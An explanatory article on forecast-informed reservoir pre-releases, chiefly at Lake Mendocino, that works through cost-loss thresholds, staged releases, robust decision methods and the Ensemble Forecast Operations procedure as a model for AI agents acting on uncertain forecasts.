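# Acting on uncertain forecasts: pre-emptive reservoir releases as a model for AI agents that control physical systems

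## How can releasing water before a flood do harm?

Pre-release means letting water out of a reservoir before a forecast flood arrives, to make room for it. Japan's government issued national guidelines for it in 2020, and in 2022 operators at 129 reservoirs released water ahead of Typhoon Nanmadol, according to *Specifications and Accuracy of Rainfall Forecast Required for Pre-Release at Multi-Purpose Reservoirs* (2023). In the United States, the Army Corps of Engineers manages flood operations at more than 700 dams. Since 2014, it and its partners have been testing forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO), a related method that uses forecasts to help decide whether to hold or release water.

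Releasing water before a storm lets a reservoir catch more of the storm's water, but the operator has to act on a prediction. If the storm doesn't come, the water has already gone downstream, and a town or farming district may be short of it by summer. A release that is too large, or that meets heavy rain lower down the valley, can flood the people it was meant to protect. If the operator instead holds the water and the storm does come, the reservoir may overfill and cause far worse damage.

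AI agents can face the same choice. These are computer programs that take in information, choose actions and carry them out with little step-by-step human direction. Anyone who puts such a program in charge of pumps, valves or gates must decide how good a prediction has to be before the program takes an irreversible action. Dam operators have worked on that question for decades.

### Water for supply and space for floods

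Lake Mendocino, in northern California, is one example. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Delaney and Mendoza, 2016), a study prepared for the Sonoma County Water Agency, describes it in detail. The lake sits behind Coyote Valley Dam on a branch of the Russian River and has two main layers. The lower layer, the conservation pool, stores water for towns, vineyards and the river flows that salmon need. Operators keep the upper layer, the flood pool, empty so that it can catch storm runoff. The agency, which manages the lake's water supply, decides releases while the water is in the conservation pool. The Army Corps of Engineers takes over when the water rises into the flood pool.

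Water can leave the lake through an outlet or over a spillway. The outlet is a gated pipe, 11 feet across, that operators open to release water. The spillway is an ungated weir, 200 feet wide, at the level where the lake holds 116,500 acre-feet. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres.) Water that rises above the weir runs over it, which keeps a flood from overtopping the dam, but operators cannot control that part of the flow.

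The boundary between the two pools moves with the calendar. Engineers call this fixed schedule the guide curve: for each date it gives the highest level at which operators may store water. In the version that Delaney and Mendoza describe, the limit was 68,400 acre-feet from November through February. It climbed from 1 March to reach 111,000 acre-feet on 10 May, and came down again in October. So the limit was lowest in the months when the big storms arrive. For flood protection the ideal reservoir is empty, and for water supply it is full. The guide curve is a compromise between them, and no forecast enters into it. The reason is partly age. American dam building peaked in the 1960s, when, as CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* recounts, forecasters could not yet predict rain and runoff reliably. (CW3E is a weather and water research centre at the University of California San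 Diego.)

In December 2012, heavy rain pushed the lake into its flood pool. The Corps's policy at the time was to drain that pool as soon as the river below could safely take the water, whatever the forecast. Nicole Choi reported in Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that later storms never arrived to refill the lake. By May 2013 the county agency had to seek emergency permission to cut the river's minimum flow. This was not strictly a pre-release, since the Corps released the water under a calendar rule and not because of a forecast, but a pre-release for a storm that never comes causes the same kind of loss. The Corps has since approved a series of trials that relax the curve. A draft announced in its *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) would let operators hold up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood pool based on five-day streamflow forecasts.

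### How long it takes to make room

The arithmetic of a reservoir is simple:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release

American operators measure flow in cubic feet per second (cfs), and one cfs running for a day comes to 1.9835 acre-feet. The full equation also subtracts evaporation and any water that goes over the spillway. Delaney and Mendoza work through one day, 8 February 1986, in a simulation (nobody made this release in reality). The lake starts at 95,842 acre-feet, 415 cfs flows in, 1,936 cfs goes out, and 4 acre-feet evaporate:

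95,842 − 4 + 1.9835 × (415 − 1,936) = 92,821 acre-feet

A full day of release has made about 3,000 acre-feet of room, less than 3 percent of what the lake holds at the spillway crest. Turning the equation round gives the time an operator needs to clear a given space:

days = space ÷ [1.9835 × (release − inflow)]

Releases have limits. In Delaney and Mendoza's model the most that operators may let out is 2,000 cfs while the lake holds less than 82,900 acre-feet, and 4,000 cfs from there up to 98,700. To clear 10,000 acre-feet at those two rates takes:

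| Inflow (cfs) | Days at 2,000 cfs | Days at 4,000 cfs |
|---|---|---|
| 415 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,500 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | never | 2.5 |

Lowering the lake from its level on that February day to the winter limit would take more than six days, even if inflow stayed steady at 415 cfs.

The Corps's manual also forbids flood releases that would push the flow downstream at the town of Hopland past roughly 8,000 cfs, above which water closes a highway bridge. When streams that the dam does not control carry the river over that limit alone, operators must cut the release to 25 cfs. They also usually leave a 20 percent margin while the river is rising. In a big storm, operators may have to nearly shut the outlet while the lake is filling fastest, so they must make most of the room in the lake before the rain arrives.

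### Forecasts and lead time

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it predicts. An operator who needs six days to clear the space wants at least six days of lead time. But forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, because small errors in the starting conditions compound (Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, 2025, *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*). Operators also lose some of the lead time before they can act. In *Anticipatory Water Management*, van Andel (2009) estimated that a ten-day European forecast took about 15 hours to reach water managers in the Netherlands. Someone then had to interpret the forecast, agree on a decision and instruct the operators.

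A single forecast also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Weather services issue ensemble forecasts, which are sets of equally likely forecasts whose spread shows the uncertainty. A common way to make one is to run the same weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The weather is less predictable in weeks when the runs diverge more. For Lake Mendocino, the federal river forecast centre produces 61 streamflow forecasts at a time, each covering the next 15 days.

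The simulation for 8 February is an example of such a forecast. It uses a hindcast, which is a forecast made afterwards for a past date, with today's model and only the information available on that date. In some of the 61 members the lake stayed below the spillway, while in others it rose close to the top of the dam or beyond. Eight days ahead, the lake was above 111,000 acre-feet in 14 members, a forecast chance of 23 percent. The flood came on 18 February and was the largest in the 26 years that Delaney and Mendoza simulated.

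Van Andel warns against treating that 23 percent as the true probability, since doing so assumes perfect probabilistic forecasts, which do not exist. An ensemble can be consistently too wet or too dry for a particular valley, so he advises water authorities to check the forecasts against their own catchment's history.

### Who bears the harm

Van Andel sorts the outcomes of flood forecasting into four kinds, as meteorologists do. In a hit, the forecast flood comes, and in a false alarm it does not. A miss is a flood that nobody forecast. In the fourth case, no flood was forecast and none came, so doing nothing was correct. If the operator acts on the forecast each time, the consequences are roughly as follows.

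| Outcome | Water users | People downstream | People around the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Usually lose little, because the flood refills the lake | A smaller flood, after some days of high river | A lower peak in the lake |
| False alarm | Lose the water until later rain replaces it | A high river, perhaps minor flooding, for no benefit | A low lake |
| Miss | Have a full lake | The larger flood, perhaps with uncontrolled flow over the spillway | The highest water, which may reach property near the shore |
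| Correct inaction | Keep their water | No harm | No harm |

A false alarm mostly harms farmers and towns, who may not feel the effects until months later, whereas a missed flood harms people on the flood plain within hours. This is one reason the two errors are so hard to weigh against each other. A false alarm can also reduce safety. Van Andel describes an operator who lowers the water below the level that keeps the embankments stable, expecting rain to raise it again.

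Releasing water early can do harm even when the forecast is right. Hui, Lund and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Pre-storm Flood Hedging Releases for a Single Reservoir*, study what they call flood hedging, releasing enough water to cause a small flood immediately in exchange for a lower chance of a bigger one later. Such a release is certain to flood the people on the lowest ground, but it may spare others.

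The four boxes also leave out forecasts that are partly right. *How well managed dams and smart forecasting can limit flooding*, an article in The Conversation, describes a manager who releases water for a storm expected upstream of the dam, only for the storm to strike downstream. The forecast amount of rain may have been right, but the release adds to the flood. Coyote Valley Dam controls only about 7 percent of the Russian River's basin, so a storm over the basin can easily miss the area above the dam. Timing matters too, because if a storm arrives a day early, the lake is only partly lowered. Wilson and colleagues conclude that forecast errors can leave operators worse off than if they had ignored the forecast.

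Van Andel counts forecast outcomes by event rather than by day, so a week of heavy rain that the forecasts caught is one hit, not seven. If each day counted separately, the hits from one long flood that was easy to forecast could outweigh the misses on several short ones.

### What nobody can take back

Operators can't stop a release at once, because a river that drops too fast strands young salmon on gravel bars. They must reduce the flow in steps. For most of the year, Delaney and Mendoza's model allows cuts of 100 cfs an hour, or 25 cfs an hour once the flow is down to 250 cfs. At those rates, it takes more than a day to reduce a release from 2,000 cfs to the 25 cfs minimum. About 1,700 acre-feet leave the lake in that time, even if the operator starts closing the gate as soon as the forecast no longer predicts a flood.

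Only later rain can replace water released before a flood, so how irreversible a release is depends on the season and the weather that follows. At Lake Mendocino, about 93 percent of the year's rain normally falls between October and May, so water released in November has months to be replaced, while water released in April has only weeks. The risk can be much smaller elsewhere. *Specifications and Accuracy of Rainfall Forecast Required for Pre-Release at Multi-Purpose Reservoirs* simulated pre-releases at 326 Japanese reservoirs, using observed rain from 17 flood seasons with errors added. Releasing too much tended not to leave a lasting shortage, but underestimating the rain often meant that operators could not avoid emergency gate openings, which send a sudden surge downstream. These reservoirs are small by world standards, and typhoons and stationary fronts bring heavy rain to Japan nearly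 every year, so the result does not carry over to a California lake at the start of a drought.

Waiting too long can also do harm that the operator can't reverse. Suppose a storm is five days off, the operator needs 10,000 acre-feet of room, the outlet can pass 2,000 cfs and 415 cfs is flowing in. Clearing the space takes 3.2 days, so the operator can wait more than a day and a half for a better forecast and still finish before the storm. After that, each further day of waiting leaves about 3,100 acre-feet less room, and nobody can recover it once the tributaries rise and the outlet has to close. If the lake then reaches the spillway, the water leaves uncontrolled. Weighing the two kinds of loss requires a decision rule, which the next section covers.

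### Why reservoirs make a useful model

Most automatic control reacts to measurements, such as by opening a gate when the water rises. Control engineers call a pre-release anticipatory control. As van Andel uses the term, this means that operators set the gates or pumps according to weather forecasts, before any instrument in the catchment can detect the event.

An AI agent could learn to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually adjusts its choices to raise its total score. This takes many trials, and nobody would allow a program to practise on a real dam. The training also needs some account of what good decisions looked like.

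Reservoir records can supply much of this. Operators log levels, inflows and releases, and weather services can archive their forecasts. When a release goes badly wrong, engineers, inquiry panels and sometimes judges examine the decisions hour by hour, as two Australian courts did for Wivenhoe Dam.

Van Andel found that long forecast archives were generally missing because weather services keep changing their models. Hindcasts, which are forecasts run for past dates, fill this gap. For the Lake Mendocino study, the river forecast centre produced more than 9,000 days of hindcasts, enough to simulate about 25 years under any release rule, although they lack the corrections that human forecasters make in practice. Even a long simulation contains only a few extreme floods.

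Water levels in the operators' logs are not always a reliable guide to storm size. Van Andel noticed that a high level sometimes reflects a mistake at the gates rather than a large storm. A storm that would have overfilled the reservoir can also leave no peak in the record, because a cautious operator had lowered the water beforehand without any rule requiring it. A person or program that learned from the levels alone would mistake that storm for an ordinary one.

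## When is it better to act early than to wait?

Meteorologists have a standard answer to a simpler version of this question, in which someone has one forecast and one chance to act on it. That answer needs two changes for a reservoir, since a storm refills the lake and the operator will have a better forecast tomorrow.

### The cost-loss rule

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, explain the standard answer with an outdoor event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel on Friday, which costs C whatever the weather does. Going ahead costs nothing if the weather is good and L if it is bad. The forecast gives a probability p of bad weather, so the average costs of the two choices are:

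cancel: C

go ahead: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

Cancelling is cheaper when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the cost-loss rule:

act when p > C/L

If cancelling costs $1,000 and a washout costs $10,000, the organiser should cancel once the chance of bad weather passes 10 percent. If cancelling costs more than a washout, the threshold is above 100 percent, so the organiser should never cancel.

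*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces the rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Researchers still use it to judge new forecasting systems, as *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does for six-hour rain forecasts. They apply the rule to past forecasts, add up what a user would have paid, and compare that total with what the user would have paid with a perfect forecast and with knowledge only of how often the event happens. The resulting score is 1 if the forecast is as good as a perfect one, and negative if it is worse than knowing only how often the event happens.

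The probability of flooding that justifies an early release depends only on the stakes, and it can be very low when a missed flood would do far more harm than an unnecessary release. If an operator's threshold is 5 percent, releases made on forecasts just above it will be false alarms about 19 times out of 20, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the operator decided badly.

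### A reservoir that refills

The cost-loss rule assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the bad weather comes. Pre-release is different, because a storm replaces the water. Let W be the value of the water lost in a false alarm, and D the flood damage that the release avoids. If the storm refills the lake completely and the release itself harms nobody, the costs are:

| | Storm comes (chance p) | No storm (chance 1 − p) |
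|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | W |
| Hold | D | 0 |

Releasing costs (1 − p)W on average and holding costs pD. Releasing is cheaper when

(1 − p)W < pD

W < pW + pD

p > W/(W + D)

With W = $2 million and D = $38 million, the threshold is 2/40, or 5 percent. Without refilling, the cost-loss rule gives 2/38, or 5.3 percent, so refilling hardly matters here. Refilling matters more when the water is more valuable. If W were $20 million, the threshold would be 53 percent without refilling and 34 percent with it.

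D covers only the damage that the release can prevent. If a flood would do $538 million of damage without a pre-release and $500 million with one, D is $38 million. *Roads or Radar*, Kim and Bickel's study of hurricane evacuation, makes the same point about storm losses in general: those that nobody can prevent don't affect the decision.

An operator can adjust the formula when the release itself does harm. If the release is certain to cause $1 million of minor flooding, the operator adds that cost to both columns of the top row, and the threshold rises to (W + 1)/(W + D), or 7.5 percent.

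W and D also change from one storm to the next, which is why van Andel rejects fixed cost-loss ratios for water management. For example, if the same water is worth $2 million in November and $10 million in April, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. Van Andel recommends that water authorities build a cost model linked to the state of the water system and run it over years of simulated operation.

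### How much to release

An operator can choose how much water to release early, as well as whether to release any. *Optimal Design of Levee and Flood Control Systems* (Hui, 2014) analyzes this choice for a reservoir above a town with a levee that may fail under high water. Releasing more water early raises the risk of failure now and lowers it during the storm. The operator should increase the release until any further increase would add as much risk now as it removes during the storm.

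Only middle-sized storms justify the risk of an early release. The reservoir and the river channel can handle a small storm anyway, and a very large one will break the levee whatever the operator does. In one of Hui's numerical cases, the forecast includes one small storm (40 percent chance), three middle-sized storms (55 percent together) and one overwhelming storm (5 percent). For a levee in good condition, the best early release was 517 cubic metres a second, which cut the chance of failure from about 17 percent to 9 percent. For a levee in poor condition, which may fail even at modest flows, the best early release was no more than the channel could carry safely.

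When Hui then added the value of lost water, the best release fell from 517 cubic metres a second to 300 or 142, depending on how much of the released water people downstream could still use. The article Hui and colleagues later published from this work reports that a wide range of releases do nearly as well as the best one, so an operator doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

### The value of waiting

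The threshold rule treats each decision as the last, but an operator can often hold the water today and reconsider tomorrow. Economists have studied this option since the 1970s. The classic papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and one by Claude Henry from the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that someone could clear for farming. Because clearing is permanent, keeping the forest leaves both choices open, and researchers may learn what it is worth in the meantime. Keeping it therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out. For the reservoir operator, this is the value of waiting.

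The value of waiting for more information can't be negative as long as the delay itself does no harm. Someone who chooses after the news arrives can always make the choice they would have made before it, and sometimes they will make a better one. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) estimates this value in a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Mexico. Developing the land had expected future benefits of $3.11 billion, against $0.76 billion for preserving it, yet the chance to learn more was still worth $0.33 billion. On those figures, developing the land straight away makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

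A release is hard to undo, which favors holding water, but waiting is also hard to undo because the outlet can't make up the lost time. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem in climate policy, where neither the spending on emission cuts nor the warming during a delay can be undone. In such cases neither choice is the safe default, and the operator has to compare the losses from releasing with the losses from waiting.

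Jewson and colleagues extend the cost-loss rule to do this. Suppose the organiser can cancel on Thursday for a small fee, C₂, or wait for Friday's forecast and cancel then for a larger fee, C₁. Let q be the chance, judged on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel. Let m be the chance of bad weather if Friday's forecast is good enough to go ahead. Cancelling on Thursday is better when

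C₂ < q × C₁ + (1 − q) × m × L

The right-hand side is the average cost of waiting. To calculate it, the organiser needs to know today's probability, how far the forecast is likely to move and how often it will miss. Jewson and colleagues tested a version of this approach on real temperature forecasts. Overall it led to better decisions than three simpler schemes, although the best of the three did better for some settings.

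### A worked example

For the reservoir with W = $2 million and D = $38 million, the chance of a storm is 10 percent today. On day 3, a new forecast will put it at 50 percent (with probability 0.2) or at zero (with probability 0.8), which averages to today's 10 percent. An operator who waits until then will have time to clear only 40 percent of the space the storm would need. Water loss is proportional to the space cleared, and flood damage to the space not cleared. As before, a storm replaces any water released.

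Either the forecast drops to zero and no storm comes (probability 0.8), it rises to 50 percent and no storm comes (0.1), or it rises to 50 percent and the storm comes (0.1).

**Never release.** The only cost is the full damage if the storm comes:

0.1 × $38m = $3.8m

The operator can wait until day 3. If the forecast then drops to zero, the operator releases no water and loses nothing. If it rises to 50 percent, far above the 5 percent threshold, the operator releases the 40 percent of the water that can still be released. A storm then does 60 percent of the damage, 0.6 × $38m = $22.8m. If no storm comes, the operator has lost 40 percent of the water, worth 0.4 × $2m = $0.8m.

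0.1 × $22.8m + 0.1 × $0.8m = $2.36m

**Release everything now.** There is no flood damage, but the water is lost unless the storm comes, which has a 90 percent chance of not happening:

0.9 × $2m = $1.8m

The operator can release 60 percent now and decide on the rest on day 3. If the forecast drops to zero, the operator stops and has lost 0.6 × $2m = $1.2m. If it rises to 50 percent, the operator releases the other 40 percent in time to prevent any storm damage. If the storm then doesn't come, the operator loses the full $2m.

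0.8 × $1.2m + 0.1 × $2m + 0.1 × 0 = $1.16m

| Plan | Forecast drops, no storm (0.8) | Forecast rises, no storm (0.1) | Forecast rises, storm (0.1) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | $38m | $3.8m |
| Wait until day 3 | 0 | $0.8m | $22.8m | $2.36m |
| Release everything now | $2m | $2m | 0 | $1.8m |
| Release 60% now, the rest on day 3 if needed | $1.2m | $2m | 0 | $1.16m |

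An operator who applied only the 5 percent threshold today would release everything, because 10 percent is above it. This is better than waiting, but it costs $0.64 million more than releasing in two stages.

The staged plan works because each part of the space has its own deadline. The operator can clear the first 60 percent only before day 3, and a 10 percent chance of a storm is enough to justify doing so. The other 40 percent can wait until day 3, when the operator will know whether the chance is zero or 50 percent. The threshold rule still applies to every part of the release, but at that part's deadline. Clearing less than 60 percent before day 3 adds $0.2 million to the average cost for each tenth of the space below that level, and clearing more adds $0.16 million for each tenth above it.

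The case for splitting the release assumes that costs rise in proportion to the volume of water released. Splitting would be less attractive if opening the gates at all had a large fixed cost, such as evacuating a campsite downstream.

### Outlet capacity and better forecasts

Suppose the operator could still clear all of the space on day 3. Nobody would then release anything before the new forecast. The only cost would come from releasing at 50 percent and seeing no storm:

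0.1 × $2m = $0.2m

The difference between $1.16 million and $0.2 million comes entirely from the speed of the outlet. Under the staged plan, every extra 10 percent of the space that the operator can clear after day 3 is worth $0.16 million per storm threat.

At Lake Mendocino, an operator needs 3.2 days to release 10,000 acre-feet at 2,000 cubic feet per second. If an operator who waits until day 3 can release only 40 percent of that volume before the storm, the storm must be about 1.3 days away by then. At 4,000 cubic feet per second, the operator could release about 90 percent in the same time, and the average cost would fall to about $0.36 million. That assumes the river below can safely carry the larger flow, which it often can't during a storm.

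Kim and Bickel find the same trade-off in hurricane evacuation. If officials could evacuate a coast instantly, they would always wait until the storm's path was clear, and the accuracy of earlier forecasts wouldn't matter. Building roads can therefore substitute for building better radar. In their model, it can also be too late to act. When an evacuation costs 1 unit and a storm does up to 5 units of damage, the best choice one step before landfall is to do nothing, even at an 87 percent chance of a strike, because evacuating so late would prevent almost none of the damage.

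In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) used US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to study decisions that officials must make 48 to 72 hours ahead. In some regions, every six hours cut from that lead time could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent.

The choice also depends on how much the operator expects the forecast to improve. Waiting has value only when the next forecast could change the decision. In the worked example, the day 3 forecast is very informative. If it could move the chance only to 14 percent or 6 percent, both above the 5 percent threshold, the operator would release everything in either case. The new forecast would then be worth nothing, and the average cost would stay at $1.8 million. A perfect forecast on day 3 would lower the average cost of the staged plan to $1.08 million, only $0.08 million less than with the imperfect forecast. Most of the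 remaining cost comes from water that the operator has to release before the day 3 forecast arrives.

Real gains from planning around future forecasts are probably smaller than in this example. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) compared a decision maker who anticipates that forecasts will improve with one who reapplies the static rule to each new forecast. For sites at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, anticipating the improvement saved up to 8 percent.

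### Three objections

This arithmetic depends on the forecast probabilities, which may be wrong. Jewson and colleagues assume that forecasters have already corrected the probabilities against past results. Real forecasts are not fully corrected, so van Andel argues that minimising expected cost at each step "may not be reliable". He proposes searching instead for the release strategy with the lowest total cost over many simulated years, so that the test includes the forecasts' past errors.

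A forecast can also be accurate on average and still mislead a particular user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes checking this directly by comparing the cost a forecast led the user to expect with the actual cost. In the reservoir example, suppose storms come only 4 percent of the time after a forecast of 10 percent. An operator who held the water would expect to lose $3.8 million on average but would actually lose $1.52 million. Releasing everything would cost $1.92 million, so the forecast would lead the operator to release the water when holding it is cheaper on average.

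Releasing early is still better than waiting as long as the true chance is above 5 percent, so the forecast could overstate the risk by nearly a factor of two without changing the decision. The staged plan is more vulnerable to a forecast that drops too low. If the forecast falls to zero while the true chance is still above 5 percent, the operator will hold back the rest of the water when they should have released it.

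A second objection is that W and D aren't the same kind of thing. D may include deaths, and W may include a farmer's livelihood or a run of salmon. Some researchers put prices on harm to people. FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026) describes a study led by the statistician Sneh Gulati that estimated the average economic cost of a hurricane injury at $133,066. Such a figure helps with planning but doesn't settle what a community should give up to prevent an injury.

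Defenders of the rule can reply that every operator already makes this trade. Someone who will release $2 million of water only when the chance of a storm passes 20 percent is acting as if the avoided damage were worth $8 million, and writing that number down at least lets other people dispute it. This is a good argument for being explicit, but it doesn't help people who disagree about the number. Van Andel's approach helps them more, because his search can treat flood damage and total cost as separate objectives and give the water authority a range of strategies to choose from.

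The third objection is that the rule can be unfair. In the worked example, the staged plan saves people on the flood plain an average of $3.8 million but costs water users an average of $1.16 million. People on the flood plain could compensate the water users in full and still be $2.64 million better off on average, but the rule doesn't require it. Hui describes a similar problem with levees on opposite banks of a river. The cheapest design for the whole system can put all of the remaining flood risk on the bank with less valuable property, and Hui suggests compensating the people there. Without compensation, a rule that adds up dollars will tend to favor people with expensive houses over people with cheap ones.

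### Choices that hold up in many futures

Wilson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in May 2025, start from the first two objections. They describe forecast-based flood operation as a case of deep uncertainty, in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The best choice can then depend heavily on numbers that nobody trusts. They recommend looking for a strategy that performs well enough across many possible futures, instead of the best one for a single estimate.

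Planners can use three methods to choose actions when forecasts are uncertain. In scenario planning, they set out a few contrasting futures and look for actions that help in all of them. With adaptive pathways, they start with a near-term plan and decide in advance which signs should trigger a switch to another, as planners on the Thames Estuary did for sea-level rise. In robust decision making, they run each strategy through many simulated futures, sometimes thousands, to find the conditions in which it fails, then revise the strategy and test it again. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future.

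The table below shows a small version of that test on the worked example, with the average cost of each plan, in millions of dollars, under four sets of assumptions. The first is the example as it stands. In the second, the forecast overstates the risk, and the true chance of a storm is 20 percent when the day 3 forecast is 50 percent. In the third, water is scarce and W is $10 million. In the fourth, the all-clear is unreliable, and a storm still comes 10 percent of the time after the forecast drops to zero.

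| Plan | As given | Risk overstated | Scarce water | Unreliable all-clear | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 3.80 | 1.52 | 3.80 | 6.84 | 5.20 |
| Wait until day 3 | 2.36 | 1.04 | 2.68 | 5.40 | 3.76 |
| Release everything now | 1.80 | 1.92 | 9.00 | 1.64 | 6.32 |
| Release 60% now, the rest on day 3 if needed | 1.16 | 1.28 | 5.80 | 2.28 | 3.12 |

The staged plan is best in only one of the four columns, but its largest regret is smaller than any other plan's. Releasing everything now, which looked reasonable in the original example, does badly when water is scarce.

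The result also shows a weakness of the method, which is that the comparison depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the unreliable all-clear, waiting until day 3 has the smallest regret. Without scarce water, releasing everything now does almost as well as the staged plan, with a largest regret of $0.88 million against $0.64 million. Water users and people on the flood plain may well disagree about which futures belong in the table, and a regret score doesn't resolve that. It also doesn't answer the fairness objection, since it still adds everyone's losses together. But it can show which disagreements affect the decision, so that people can focus on those.

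Using these methods hour by hour is also new. Planners have mostly applied them to decisions that span decades, and Wilson and colleagues found no case of adaptive pathways in reservoir operation. A full analysis may take too long to run during a storm, so they suggest running simulations beforehand and giving operators rules to switch between as the lake level and the type of storm change. Operators in the FIRO programme already do something similar but simpler. They agree in advance on a risk tolerance curve, which sets the highest forecast chance of overfilling they will accept at each lead time before they release water.

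## How do operators turn a forecast into a release?

Operators need a procedure that turns a forecast and a risk tolerance curve into a gate setting. For Lake Mendocino, engineers developed one called Ensemble Forecast Operations (EFO). Chris Delaney, an engineer at the county water agency, built the first version in 2015 as a personal research project, according to CW3E's 2020 notice on the published method.

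Full EFO drops the guide curve. The lake may fill to its usual summer limit of 111,000 acre-feet in mid-January, as long as the forecasts stay dry enough. That limit is 5,500 acre-feet below the spillway.

### Ensemble Forecast Operations, step by step

Delaney and Mendoza set out the calculation. A program does the arithmetic, but a patient person could do it by hand:

1. Take the 61 streamflow forecasts. For each one, work out how much water the lake would hold on each of the next 15 days if nobody released any flood water.
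2. For each of those days, count the members in which the lake passes 111,000 acre-feet, and divide by 61. This is the forecast risk.
3. Compare the risk with the risk tolerance curve. If it is low enough on all 15 days, release only what water users and fish downstream need.
4. If the risk is too high on some day, rank the members that pass the threshold. Set aside as many of the wettest as the curve allows. The releases must bring the others down to the threshold.
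5. For each of those others, spread the excess water evenly over the days up to that point. If the release on any day would break a limit (the permitted outlet flow, 8,000 cfs at Hopland, or the speed at which the release may change), cut it to the limit and move the difference to earlier days.
6. Write down the first day's release from each of these schedules. Today's release is the largest of them.
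7. Tomorrow, throw away the rest of the plan and start again with the new forecast.

In the hindcast for 8 February 1986, 14 of the 61 forecast members passed the storage threshold on day 8. The risk curve allowed 3.3 percent of members, or two, to pass it at that lead time, so the releases had to keep the other 12 from doing so. The wettest of those 12 was over the threshold by 10,603 acre-feet, or 668 cfs over eight days. But the limits allowed no release in that member on days 7 and 8, so the full volume had to be released in the first six days, at 891 cfs. The same calculation for day 12 gave 1,936 cfs, the highest figure for any of the 15 days, so that became the release for 8 February.

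In *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino* (Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, 2019), the simulated operator kept releasing water for seven days before the flood, which took the lake below the level the guide curve would have required. When the flood arrived, the operator cut releases to a minimum and let the lake rise.

### A ten-member example

Suppose a lake holds 100,000 acre-feet and the threshold is still 111,000. The operator has ten forecasts instead of 61 and checks three lead times instead of 15. The table shows the projected storage with no flood releases, in thousands of acre-feet.

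| Member | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 103 | 104 |
| B | 101 | 104 | 106 |
| C | 102 | 105 | 107 |
| D | 102 | 106 | 109 |
| E | 102 | 107 | 110 |
| F | 103 | 108 | 112 |
| G | 103 | 109 | 118 |
| H | 104 | 110 | 121 |
| I | 105 | 123 | 127 |
| J | 107 | 130 | 134 |
| Forecast risk | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Accepted risk | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Day 5 requires no action. For day 10, the operator may disregard one member, J, but must lower storage in I by 12,000 acre-feet, which takes 605 cfs over ten days. Suppose, though, that in both I and J the storm swells the river below the dam on days 8 to 10 and the outlet has to close. The operator then has seven days to release the water, at 864 cfs. For day 15, the operator may disregard H, I and J. Of the remaining two, F and G, G needs the larger release, 7,000 acre-feet over 15 days, or 235 cfs. Today's release is the highest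 of these rates, 864 cfs.

Today's release depends heavily on how much risk the operator tolerates on day 10. If the operator accepted no risk, J would count too, and the release would rise to 1,368 cfs. If the operator accepted a 20 percent risk, day 10 would require nothing, and the release would fall to 235 cfs.

If the forecast turns dry tomorrow, the operator has lost about 1,700 acre-feet of water. If J is right and the operator never changes the plan, the lake reaches 118,000 acre-feet on day 10 and spills. The operator would probably release more as the storm came nearer, because more members would show it and the operator would accept less risk.

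The method counts the members over the threshold but fails to account for how far over the wettest ones are. If J ended at 150,000 acre-feet instead of 130,000, today's release would be the same.

### Choosing the risk tolerance curve

Delaney and Mendoza's 2016 curve sets the acceptable risk at zero for the first six days, then raises it to 30 percent on day 15. This shape fits the earlier argument about waiting, because the outlet has less time to clear the space as a storm gets closer. Delaney and Mendoza found the curve by trial and error, adjusting it to keep as much water as possible without causing more spills than the existing rules.

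Delaney, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions*, made the search more systematic. They couldn't try every curve, because 15 lead times with 61 possible settings each allow about 6 × 10²⁶ of them. So they first simulated an operator who knew the future inflows exactly. For each simulated day, they started from this operator's lake level and used the real ensemble forecast to calculate the risk over the next 15 days with no releases. Each day gave one candidate curve, and one set of 16 years produced 1,124 different candidates.

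They then ran the lake under every candidate and scored the results:

score = (S + Q) × N

S measures how much water the lake held on 10 May, on a scale from the worst candidate (0) to the best (1). Q measures, on the same kind of scale, how little water passed Hopland above flood stage. N is 0 if the lake spilled even once and 1 if it never did. Adding S and Q with equal weight is a judgment about how much stored water is worth compared with avoiding floods, even though the formula contains no dollar values. N effectively rules out any candidate that spills, and Delaney and colleagues included it because reservoir operators had said they strongly disliked spills.

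To test the method, they split the record five different ways, each time tuning a curve on 16 years and trying it on the other ten. Three of the splits produced the same curve, which became the final choice. In another split, the 16 tuning years left out the flood of 1986. The curve tuned on those years kept more water than the others and performed very well until the simulation reached 1986, when the lake spilled and the score dropped to zero.

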